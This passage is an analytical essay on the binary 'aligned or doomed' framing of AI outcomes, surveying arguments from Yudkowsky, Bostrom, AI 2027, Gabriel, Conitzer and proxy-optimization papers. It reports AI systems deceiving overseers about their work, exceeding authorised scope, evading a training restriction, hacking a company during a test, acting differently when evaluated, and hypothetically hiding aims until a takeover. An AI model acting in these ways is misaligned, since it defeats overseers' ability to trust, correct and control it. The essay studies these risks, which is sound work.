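# The Aligned-or-Unaligned Framing of AI Outcomes and Its Critics

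## What the binary framing says and where it came from

Many writers on advanced artificial intelligence describe two possible outcomes of building an AI far more capable than people. If the AI's goals match people's goals, the future goes very well, and if they don't, humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over what happens. This binary framing appears throughout two decades of books, papers and forecasts about AI risk. It affects which research and policies people think are worth pursuing, and critics have attacked nearly every part of it.

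Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains that matter, including practical ones such as persuasion and strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the relevant people intend or value, and misaligned (or unaligned) if its aims differ from theirs. Control means people's ability to correct, restrict or shut down a system, whatever its aims. A company could control a misaligned system by keeping it on a closely monitored server. It could also have an aligned system that it had no means of switching off.

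The idea of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in the critical essay *Endgame Philosophy*). People can live through the second kind, in which humanity's potential for a good future is curtailed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) even includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most capable technology that is feasible).

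### Four claims

The framing packs together four claims, and it helps to give each a name.

1. Build or forgo: people either build superintelligence or forgo it, and forgoing it is a failure or at best a delay.
2. Aligned or not: a superintelligence is either aligned or misaligned.
3. Catastrophe: if it is misaligned, the result is existential catastrophe.
4. Good future: if it is aligned, the result is very good.

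The build-or-forgo claim combines a forecast that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, so holding off only buys time, with a judgement that a civilisation that never built it would have fallen badly short. A person can accept either without the other. The remaining claims cover only futures with superintelligence, and they imply that outcomes in those futures fall into two clusters with a gap between them. To get two clusters across all futures, one must also either count the futures without superintelligence as failures or deny that they last.

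Few authors defend all four claims without qualification, so it matters which one a critic disputes. If alignment comes in degrees, the catastrophe and good-future claims could both be true of the extreme cases but not apply to the rest. If an aligned superintelligence could still bring about a bad future, say by faithfully serving a dictator, then the good-future claim is false, but there is no less reason to worry about misaligned AI. Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence would be perfectly fine rejects only the build-or-forgo claim, and may fear misaligned AI more than anyone else in the debate.

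This framing is often confused with another alleged binary, which divides people into those who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about future AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) label the two stereotypes behind such disputes "Ethics" and "Alignment", and argue that they describe the field poorly. People in both supposed camps doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Many other disagreements, such as those about open-source models,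 don't match the two labels. Bristow and colleagues do find one real underlying difference, which is how likely people think it is that AI agents will escape all control. That dispute is about probability, so someone who thinks uncontrollable AI very unlikely can still believe that, if it came, there would be no middle outcome.

### From "friendly" to "aligned"

The oldest part of the framing is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own design would get better at doing so with each round, and would soon far surpass any human mind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from his proposal. If the process is fast enough, the first machine to go through it has no rivals of comparable ability, and a great deal depends on its goals.

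Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anybody to turn Good's idea into a warning, at first expected only a favorable outcome. The binary framing came about when he added failure as a second possibility. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls believing that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity (another name for the explosion), the Singularity itself would be too smart to be corrupted or lost. In an early technical report, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he already asks whether a human-level or more-than-human mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". By his own later account, though, he accepted the need for friendly AI for some time before he felt that failure was really possible.

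The mature version of the framing appears in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Near the end, he compares an intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip, which gravity tilts further once it starts to tilt. A dead planet, by contrast, is stable. Present civilisation is neither exploding nor dead, and he suspects that it cannot stay that way, so the alternatives "boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

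Yudkowsky supports this by pointing out that to last a million years, a species has to push its yearly chance of extinction almost to zero. A constant risk of one in a million per year leaves about a 37% chance of surviving that long, and a risk of one in a hundred thousand leaves a chance of about 1 in 22,000. He argues that human institutions have never shown that sort of competence, so humanity needs better minds than it has. This last step is weak, because the calculation doesn't show that only greater intelligence could bring the risk down far enough. A species that spread to many planets, or gave up its most dangerous technologies, might manage some of the reduction by other means.

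Yudkowsky offers this either-or as a suspicion about the very long run, and he concedes that, as logic, the argument "contains holes". He names one, the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring that a powerful mind will do something merely because it could. Minds have motives, he argues, and don't drift blindly towards one stable state or another. He also leaves open that "becoming smarter", one of the two options, could mean enhancing human brains rather than building superintelligent AI, although he expects AI to arrive first.

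The chapter bases its claims about both catastrophe and a good future on one premise about an AI's power. An AI with molecular nanotechnology, or a comparably fast way to manufacture things, could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals. If those goals make no special provision for people, people would not survive. If they do, the AI could solve any problem solvable by moving atoms or thinking creatively, and curing cancer would be a minor example. The scale of this power rules out intermediate outcomes, since a weaker system with slightly wrong goals would do slightly wrong things. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but gave no narrow confidence interval, and he insisted that a sound strategy must not leave the world worse off if the jumps never came.

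At that time, Yudkowsky saw little hope of forgoing AI. He sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate, and he thought that halting a technology usually required everyone, which was nearly impossible because someone would eventually build it. He worried most about confident mistakes. In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if the builders know that they don't know, but that researchers who wrongly believe their system will be friendly could cause a disaster.

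"Aligned" later replaced "friendly". The Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* explains the change as an attempt to drop the older word's utopian associations and to stress that the hard part was getting a superintelligent system to do anything safe or reliable at all. The new word sets a lower standard. A friendly superintelligence brings a good future almost by definition if "friendly" means "good for humanity", but if "aligned" means only "does what its operators intend", the claim that an aligned superintelligence brings a good future needs a separate argument.

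### Bostrom's default outcome

Bostrom gave the framing its most careful philosophical treatment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Oxford Martin School's synopsis of the book opens with a comparison to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence, but humans get to make the first move.

The argument for catastrophe has three main parts. First, intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system might have almost any final goal (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis). Second, most final goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Third, the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead over everyone else to get its way completely. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) adds that people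 might not see the trouble coming, because an AI without such an advantage could hide its intentions until it was too strong to resist. He calls this the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour during testing is little proof that a system is safe, and people lose the chance to correct a flawed system while the harm from its flaws is still tolerable.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give reasons to expect machines to take control of the future suddenly. One is a computing overhang, in which so much hardware is already available when the crucial software arrives that developers can immediately run it at enormous scale. Like nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's chapter, a sudden takeover would leave no time for partial successes and partial failures to play out.

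Bostrom's conclusion in *Superintelligence* is much weaker than "aligned or doomed". In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2017) reconstructs the book's central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is *a plausible* default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and that the explosion is itself a serious possibility. Brundage's *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review written partly to correct misreadings, highlights an early passage where Bostrom allows that "a wide range of outcomes" may have a significant chance of occurring. That range includes extremely good outcomes and human extinction, and the passage does not exclude outcomes in between.

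Bostrom's argument relies heavily on a single dominant agent, which he calls a singleton, and Palladium's essayist attacks that assumption. The essayist argues that no mind or state has ever stayed unified without outside pressure, so an AI that took over the world would split into warring factions and lose its original values. As a sign that the obstacle is mathematical, the essayist cites results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. These results are suggestive at best, since a system can remain stable in practice without being able to prove that it will. The essayist instead expects a future of competing machine life, which might well be incompatible with ordinary human beings. If the essayist is right, aligned superintelligence could not deliver a lasting utopia, but the catastrophe claim would remain largely intact.

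### The framing as a premise

By the late 2010s some researchers had started to take the two clusters as given. G Gordon Worley III first posted a paper in 2018 that bases a rule for choosing research on them. In the introduction to the revised version, *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) wrote that superintelligent AGI would "likely" bring either existential catastrophe or massive benefits, with "little room for mildly bad, mildly good, or neutral outcomes". In the abstract he stated without qualification that the outcomes are bimodal. He supported the claim by citing Bostrom's book, which is more cautious than either version. He also assumed, without argument, that somebody will eventually build AGI.

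Worley concludes from this premise that researchers should prefer rejecting a proposed alignment method that would have worked to trusting one that fails, because the first mistake causes some delay and the second means losing everything.

An illustrative calculation, not Worley's own, shows how much it matters to leave out middling outcomes. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose also that rejecting a method guarantees success later, which favors caution, but that the delay reduces the future's value by a small amount *d*. A method with probability *q* of working is then worth adopting only if *q* > 1 − *d*. If the delay loses 1% of the future's value, the method must be more than 99% likely to work. If a failed method instead leads to a mediocre future worth *m*, the condition becomes *q* > 1 − *d*/(1 − *m*), and with *m* at 0.9 the required probability drops to 90%.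 The case for extreme caution about unproven methods therefore depends on how bad a typical failure is, and the two-cluster premise assumes the answer.

Worley's own examples contain mild failures. In one, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. An AI convinced that the Golden Rule is a moral fact concludes that Alice must not want cake herself, because she would rather others didn't eat it, and it reasons the same way about Bob and pie. Both end up worse off, but the result isn't an existential catastrophe. Elsewhere Worley describes one AI as less "efficient" than another at satisfying human values, which implies that alignment comes in degrees. The toy case doesn't refute the premise, because a superintelligence making the same kind of error about everything at once might do enormous damage. But the argument needs an account of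 how errors grow with power, and Worley doesn't give one.

### Two versions from 2025

The starkest popular statement is the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and they mean "everyone" literally. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review, explains that the thesis applies to superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions. The reviewer would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

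Soares summarized the reasoning in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. An AI that mostly does what its developers want during training may still want something slightly different, and that difference can become very large once the AI is much more capable. He compared this to human evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweet things in an environment where sweetness was a fair guide to nourishment, and then became clever enough to manufacture sweets. Soares's argument offers an account of how small errors grow, which Worley's paper lacks. But it relies on an analogy, and a critic can ask whether engineers who inspect and retrain a system many times are really in the same position as natural selection.

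Yudkowsky and Soares hold a different subset of the four claims than the older texts suggest. They are among the firmest defenders of the catastrophe claim, but they don't regard forgoing superintelligence as a failure, and they want governments to ban it for now. On the book's companion site, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* responds to people who fear that others will die because of the delay. It argues that narrowly focused AI can speed up medical research without the risk of building superintelligence, and that brain preservation might keep the dying in a state from which later medicine could revive them, though nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. In 2008 Yudkowsky considered a general halt nearly impossible, but by 2025 he was asking for one.

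The other influential version from that year is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It is a detailed, month-by-month scenario with two endings about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate its own AI research. In late 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their most advanced system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind.

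In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal, and around 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and returns to systems whose written reasoning people can check. These changes lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee, a settlement with China, and great prosperity.

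*AI 2027* splits into two endings when people decide whether to slow AI development, and that decision determines whether the resulting AI is aligned. Superintelligence arrives soon in both endings, so the scenario doesn't show what forgoing it would be like. The happier ending is deliberately flawed, because a handful of people on one committee end up with more power than any government has ever had, and the good future depends on their using it well. Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the scenario as an attempt at prediction, not a recommendation. They say the slowdown ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is, and that they don't endorse many of the choices people make in it.

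## Whether alignment is a yes-or-no property

The claim that every AI system is either aligned or unaligned is informative only if one property matters far more than the rest and advanced systems either have nearly all of it or badly lack it. Otherwise, the claim is true only in the trivial sense that any system either meets a given definition of "aligned" or doesn't. In the same sense, everyone is either under 180 centimetres tall or not, even though height varies continuously.

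### Aligned with what, and with whom

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment narrowly. He calls a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it isn't. This definition concerns motive rather than success, so a system that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is still aligned. Christiano words the definition as an either-or, but trying can be partial. An AI system might work hard for one client and neglect another, as an employee may.

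Under other definitions, an aligned system needs more than good intentions towards its operator. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with. To see how these differ, suppose a landlord, Anna, tells the AI system that manages her building to fill the empty flats by Friday.

- Instructions: the system does what she literally said. It lets the flats for a pound a month.
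- Expressed intentions: it does what she meant, and finds tenants at ordinary rents.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her past behaviour implies. Anna has always turned away families with children, so the system does too.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Families stay longer and cost her less, so it accepts them.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for her. The work is ruining her health, so it urges her to sell half the building.
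- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines that. It keeps a frail tenant in his home, although a newcomer would pay more.

Suppose Anna asks an AI system to evict a frail man because she wants the money. If the system evicts him, it is aligned with her intentions but not with the values of most people who hear the story. If it refuses, the reverse is true.

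Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, favors aligning AI with values because he finds faults in the other targets he considers. A system that obeys instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. People's choices are consistent with many different sets of goals, so a system can't infer their goals from their choices alone, and people who have had hard lives often learn to want too little. Rational, well-informed people can still want cruel things. An act such as stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong. Choosing values as the target raises the question of whose values to use. Since people with different moral beliefs are unlikely to agree on one true morality, Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles they could all accept as fair.

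Alignment also depends on whom the system is meant to serve. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers of products already in use should consider only the user's goals and well-being or other people's as well. Anna's system could serve only Anna, or her tenants too. It could also serve the company that sold it to her, for instance by steering her towards that company's overpriced insurance.

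Having several definitions doesn't by itself make alignment a matter of degree, because each definition could still have a sharp yes or no. But it is a problem for the binary framing as a whole. The prediction of catastrophe is most convincing when "misaligned" means that a system isn't trying to do what anybody wants, and the prediction of a very good future when "aligned" means acting on justified values for everyone's benefit. A superintelligent version of Anna's obedient, evicting system fits neither description. A writer who uses only the narrow definition has to explain why obedient AI would bring a good future, while one who uses only the broad definition has to explain why every departure from justified values would be a disaster.

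Gabriel also distinguishes minimalist from maximalist alignment. Minimalist alignment ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, while maximalist alignment requires the correct or best scheme, applied across a society or the world. He writes that a system could be safe and reliable and "still a long way from what is best". In theory, this leaves a wide range between unsafe and best. Whether a superintelligence could stay in that range depends partly on how much damage small errors in values do in a very powerful system.

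### Alignment without control

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The paper treats alignment and control as separate problems, which gives four possible outcomes, depending on whether a system is aligned and whether people control it. The table below keeps the paper's layout but uses invented cases about a very powerful AI system that runs a country's electricity grid.

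| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **In control** | Power is cheap and reliable, and engineers can override any decision. | To reduce reported outages, the system switches off fault sensors in poor districts. Engineers notice and retrain it. |
| **Loss of control** | Power stays cheap and reliable for decades, but no government can switch the system off or change its priorities. | The system diverts power to its own computers and defeats every attempt to stop it, while hospitals go dark. |

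Druzin and colleagues hold that the outcome is catastrophic only if an AI system is both misaligned and out of human control. They regard either problem alone as bad but bearable, and arguably prefer an aligned system that nobody controls to a misaligned one that people can correct. On this view, alignment is a failsafe in case control is lost.

Their claim is too strong. Druzin and colleagues say that people could correct the course of a misaligned system they still control and avert further damage, but this doesn't undo damage already done. Stopping a system can take time. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training, which had no permission to use the internet, got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped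 about two and a half hours later. Nothing terrible happened in that time, but a system able to release an engineered virus might need less time to do irreparable harm. One could answer that people who can't prevent such harm aren't really in control, but that would make the claim true by definition.

An aligned system beyond anyone's control could also be a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues concede that people would lose much of their agency to a "digital overlord". If engineers in 1750 had built such a system and made it faithful to the prevailing values of their society, it would have protected slavery, and no later movement could have changed its values. That would plausibly count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even though humanity survived. A defender might reply that a truly aligned system would respect people's wish to correct it and hand back control. Perhaps it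 would, but then people would not have permanently lost control, so the case would no longer be an example of an aligned system beyond anyone's control.

Whether the outcome that Druzin and colleagues rank as best deserves that rank depends on how alignment is defined. Their text defines it as acting on the intended goals of developers, policymakers or other stakeholders, while their table describes the aligned system as promoting human flourishing. An AI that obeys a tyrant would meet the text's definition, but few people would call that the best outcome.

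Of the four combinations of alignment and control, a system with neither is still the most dangerous. But the binary framing usually leaves out misaligned systems that people can correct, which AI companies already deal with whenever they catch a model misbehaving. Leaving them out is reasonable only if control is bound to fail against a superintelligence, which is a forecast and doesn't follow from the meaning of "aligned".

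### What ants could ask of people

So far the examples have assumed that people would recognise a well-aligned system when they saw one. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts this for an AI whose intelligence exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds an ant's. Such an AI would have options that people can't conceive of, so nobody can give examples of them. Conitzer instead supposes that ants had somehow managed to direct human beings, and writes seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them. He assumes that the ants' method works and asks only whether they would be satisfied with the result, judged by their own concepts.

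In the opening memoir, people build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, much as ants might wish. Then a disease kills many of the ants, and the humans don't know what to do because they never took up science. In the next memoir, people have more freedom and enjoy killing anteaters, and the outcome is worse. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the colonies so they can enjoy spearing them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody can explain farms to them.

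Conitzer then considers three restrictions on what people may do. In the first, they may study disease in their spare time but must go on acting as before. In the second, they may only give the ants information, as in some proposals for an AI that only answers questions, but ants cannot understand infection. In the third, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, such as leading a sick ant away from the colony, so they cannot make a drug. In each case, many colonies die of a fungus that humans in a better position to help might have stopped.

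In one of the last two memoirs, people treat the ant hill as sacred and use whole planets to protect it from new diseases, volcanoes and meteorites. The ants are safe, but they can never leave Earth, because moving them would violate the sacred concept. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides to send some of them travelling at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. An ant that could have a view about that would be a different sort of creature, and Conitzer isn't sure the Council's question has an answer.

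He concludes that no version of alignment appears completely satisfactory. If moral realism is true, meaning that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on what anyone thinks, then a superintelligence might discover them, and people might feel safer leaving decisions to it. But the right thing, he notes, might be to let humanity gradually die out. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't think this makes the work hopeless, since computer scientists often find decent approximate answers to problems they have given up on solving both efficiently and exactly.

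The comparison with ants may exaggerate the difficulty. Conitzer considers the possibility that people, with time and help, will always be able to follow an AI's reasoning. He isn't persuaded, partly because people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. Another reply is that people, unlike ants, can give instructions about things they don't understand. They could tell an AI to do nothing irreversible unless they agreed to it after hearing the clearest available explanation. But like the rule about recognisable actions, this would put any benefit that nobody can explain out of reach.

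The memoirs raise more doubt about what counts as aligned than about what counts as unaligned. None of them describes a clear success, but the anteater farms are a clear failure, and Conitzer thinks that ants who understood them would rather have no humans around. The ants protected from meteorites are much better off than the ants dying of fungus, though neither group gets everything it might have wanted. The outcomes range from terrible to quite good, and it isn't obvious where "aligned" begins.

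### How companies grade alignment

AI companies already measure alignment by degrees. Anthropic ran an automated audit of roughly 2,000 simulated situations before releasing its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that the model's scores are the best of any model to date, and that it is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, although outside evaluators also tested the model before release.

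A single overall grade can hide mixed results. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. That last result is not a failure of alignment if alignment means doing what the user wants, but it may be under other definitions.

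Anthropic separately rates the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm, and this rating rose during 2026 even as audit scores improved. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 in June, Anthropic rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, it found no new concerning alignment properties. By 1 September, when it published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5 got the same rating three weeks later.

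A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that it was the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin" but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each incident does four times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

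In September 2026, OpenAI had to turn grades like these into a decision about whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and it cancelled the release planned for October. The model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist.

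Releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, but OpenAI made it by setting a bar on a continuous scale, which Jain said the model "didn't quite meet". A different company might have set the bar elsewhere. OpenAI did release the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, though it was far from faultless. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in a simulation.

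### The threshold reply

A defender of the binary framing can accept all these measurements and still argue that they measure the wrong thing. On this view, current models do little harm because they aren't capable of more. A system capable of taking power from humanity would face a different choice, and it would either take power or not. Overstepping in 2% of tests doesn't mean that it would take only a small share of power. Druzin and colleagues stress that people may get only one chance, because they couldn't correct the mistake once a misaligned system had escaped their control.

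A simple example strengthens this reply by showing how a small difference in motive could produce a sudden difference in behaviour. Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continuing to serve people at *c*. It attempts a takeover when its estimated probability of success, *p*, is greater than *c*. A system that is nearly content to serve, with *c* at 0.95, behaves perfectly when *p* is 50% or 90%. At 96% it attempts a takeover, although its goals haven't changed. Every earlier test of its behaviour would have been reassuring. A system with *c* at 1 or above would never try, however powerful it became. So there may well be a sharp line between systems that would prefer to take power if they were sure of success and systems that wouldn't, and good results on today's tests don't show which side a system is on.

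Some evidence suggests that models already act differently when they suspect a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Anthropic still judged the model well aligned in the Opus 4.6 system card, with a low overall rate of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz agrees that the effect hadn't yet distorted the results much, but he is more worried about the trend. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the true risk keeps rising until something goes wrong, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modestly reassuring.

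The argument requires an AI with stable preferences that it conceals and bases its calculations on. Present models are less consistent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely in the models it covers, and considers those models unlikely to have strong covert abilities. But it lists as a limitation that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger, which is what someone who believes in a threshold would fear.

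If misalignment depends on context, there is no single answer to whether a given model would take power, and it matters how often the model would try. Even a low rate can make at least one attempt nearly certain, given enough occasions. A model that attempts a takeover on one occasion in a million has about a 63% chance of making at least one attempt over a million independent occasions. An attempt might fail, and other copies of the same model might not join in, although Mint reports that in the summer of 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents ended up hacking into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test.

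AI may also gain power gradually. A system that could seize a company's servers but not a country would have reason to try the smaller takeover first, unless it were patient enough to wait. Failed or partial attempts would then warn people before the decisive one. The threshold reply is therefore strongest if AI gains power quickly or hides its aims well, and whether either will happen is an open question.

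Even if there is a sharp line between systems that would take power and systems that wouldn't, it doesn't separate good futures from bad ones. Anna's building manager might never consider disobeying her, and it would still evict the frail tenant. A superintelligence that wouldn't take power could be wise and fair to everyone, or it could skillfully carry out one person's petty wishes.

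## Whether misaligned AI must mean catastrophe

The catastrophe claim is that if a superintelligence took control of the world, the result would be catastrophic even if its aims were close to people's but not quite the same. The usual defence combines two arguments, either of which could be right without the other. The first, about value, is that small errors become enormous losses when a very powerful agent acts on them. The second, about survival, is that such an agent would gain by removing people or taking what they need to live.

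### The fragility of value

In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it reliably inherit human morals in detail. To support this, he imagines three minds, each lacking just one part of human values.

- One has no sense of boredom. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
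- One wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- One values everything except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

*Complexity of value*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, compares giving an AI nearly the right values to dialling a phone number. Getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

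Yudkowsky says that more than one kind of error would be fatal on its own, not that every error would be. The catastrophe claim requires the stronger premise that the errors AI developers are likely to make include a fatal one.

Katja Grace disputes this step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that omitting a whole component of human values is different from getting it slightly wrong. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never omit the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as somebody writing down human values from memory might omit boredom. A system that learns from a vast number of examples should make smaller, subtler errors. Grace says she can't describe values that are close enough to ours to result from such training but would still be disastrous. She also notes that people's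 values differ, so "human values" covers a range, and a slightly misaligned AI might fall within it.

The comparison with faces overlooks that an agent pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest, while an image generator produces typical faces. If you search for the picture that a face detector rates most face-like, you can end up with a pattern that people don't recognise as a face, even though the detector is accurate on ordinary photographs. The argument for fragility therefore depends on how an intensive search affects small errors, which several researchers have tried to work out mathematically.

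### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the case where an objective omits something people value. People care about a number of attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. People give a robot a proxy for their values that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot raises its score on that proxy as far as it can.

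They prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the robot could reduce that attribute a little and raise its score by using the freed resources for an attribute the proxy includes.

An example from the philosopher Sven Neth shows the size of the effect. People care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, so the value of a state is *x* + *y*. Resources limit them to states where 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither can fall below 0. The best they can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that counts only happiness will raise it to about 4.25 and let beauty fall to 0, for a total of 4.25. That is worse for a society that started with 3 of each, but slightly better for one that started with 2 of each,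 even though the robot ignored beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. First, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, the set of possible states at least as good as any given level must be compact, which roughly means that if you keep moving in one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. In the example, if beauty could fall to −100, the robot would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would be about −96.

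Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are a poor guide to when proxies fail. The theorem describes what would happen if an attribute could fall very far, which may not be possible. The compactness condition also means that the theorem doesn't apply if there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can fail in that case too.

Neth proposes a different condition: some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and any possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, a robot that keeps maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than when it started. The condition seems plausible for much of what people care about and find hard to measure. But "worse than today" is a far weaker conclusion than "catastrophe", and it applies only after some unspecified length of time.

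The model also includes ways to avoid the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no such damage if it holds fixed every attribute the proxy leaves out. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy so that it always counts what matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal. Neth objects that people would have to measure the very things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. He considers the more modest policy of stopping the robot when things start getting worse, which requires people to notice the decline, identify its cause, and still be able to switch the robot off. In this model, misalignment is ruinous only when people also lose control, much as Druzin and colleagues hold.

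### When a goal is almost exactly right

An agent could care about everything that people care about and still make mistakes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study an agent whose training guarantees that its values closely match human ones. The simplest version of their model has four parts.

1. *X* is a finite set of states that the world could be in. The human value function, *f*, gives each state a number from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best.
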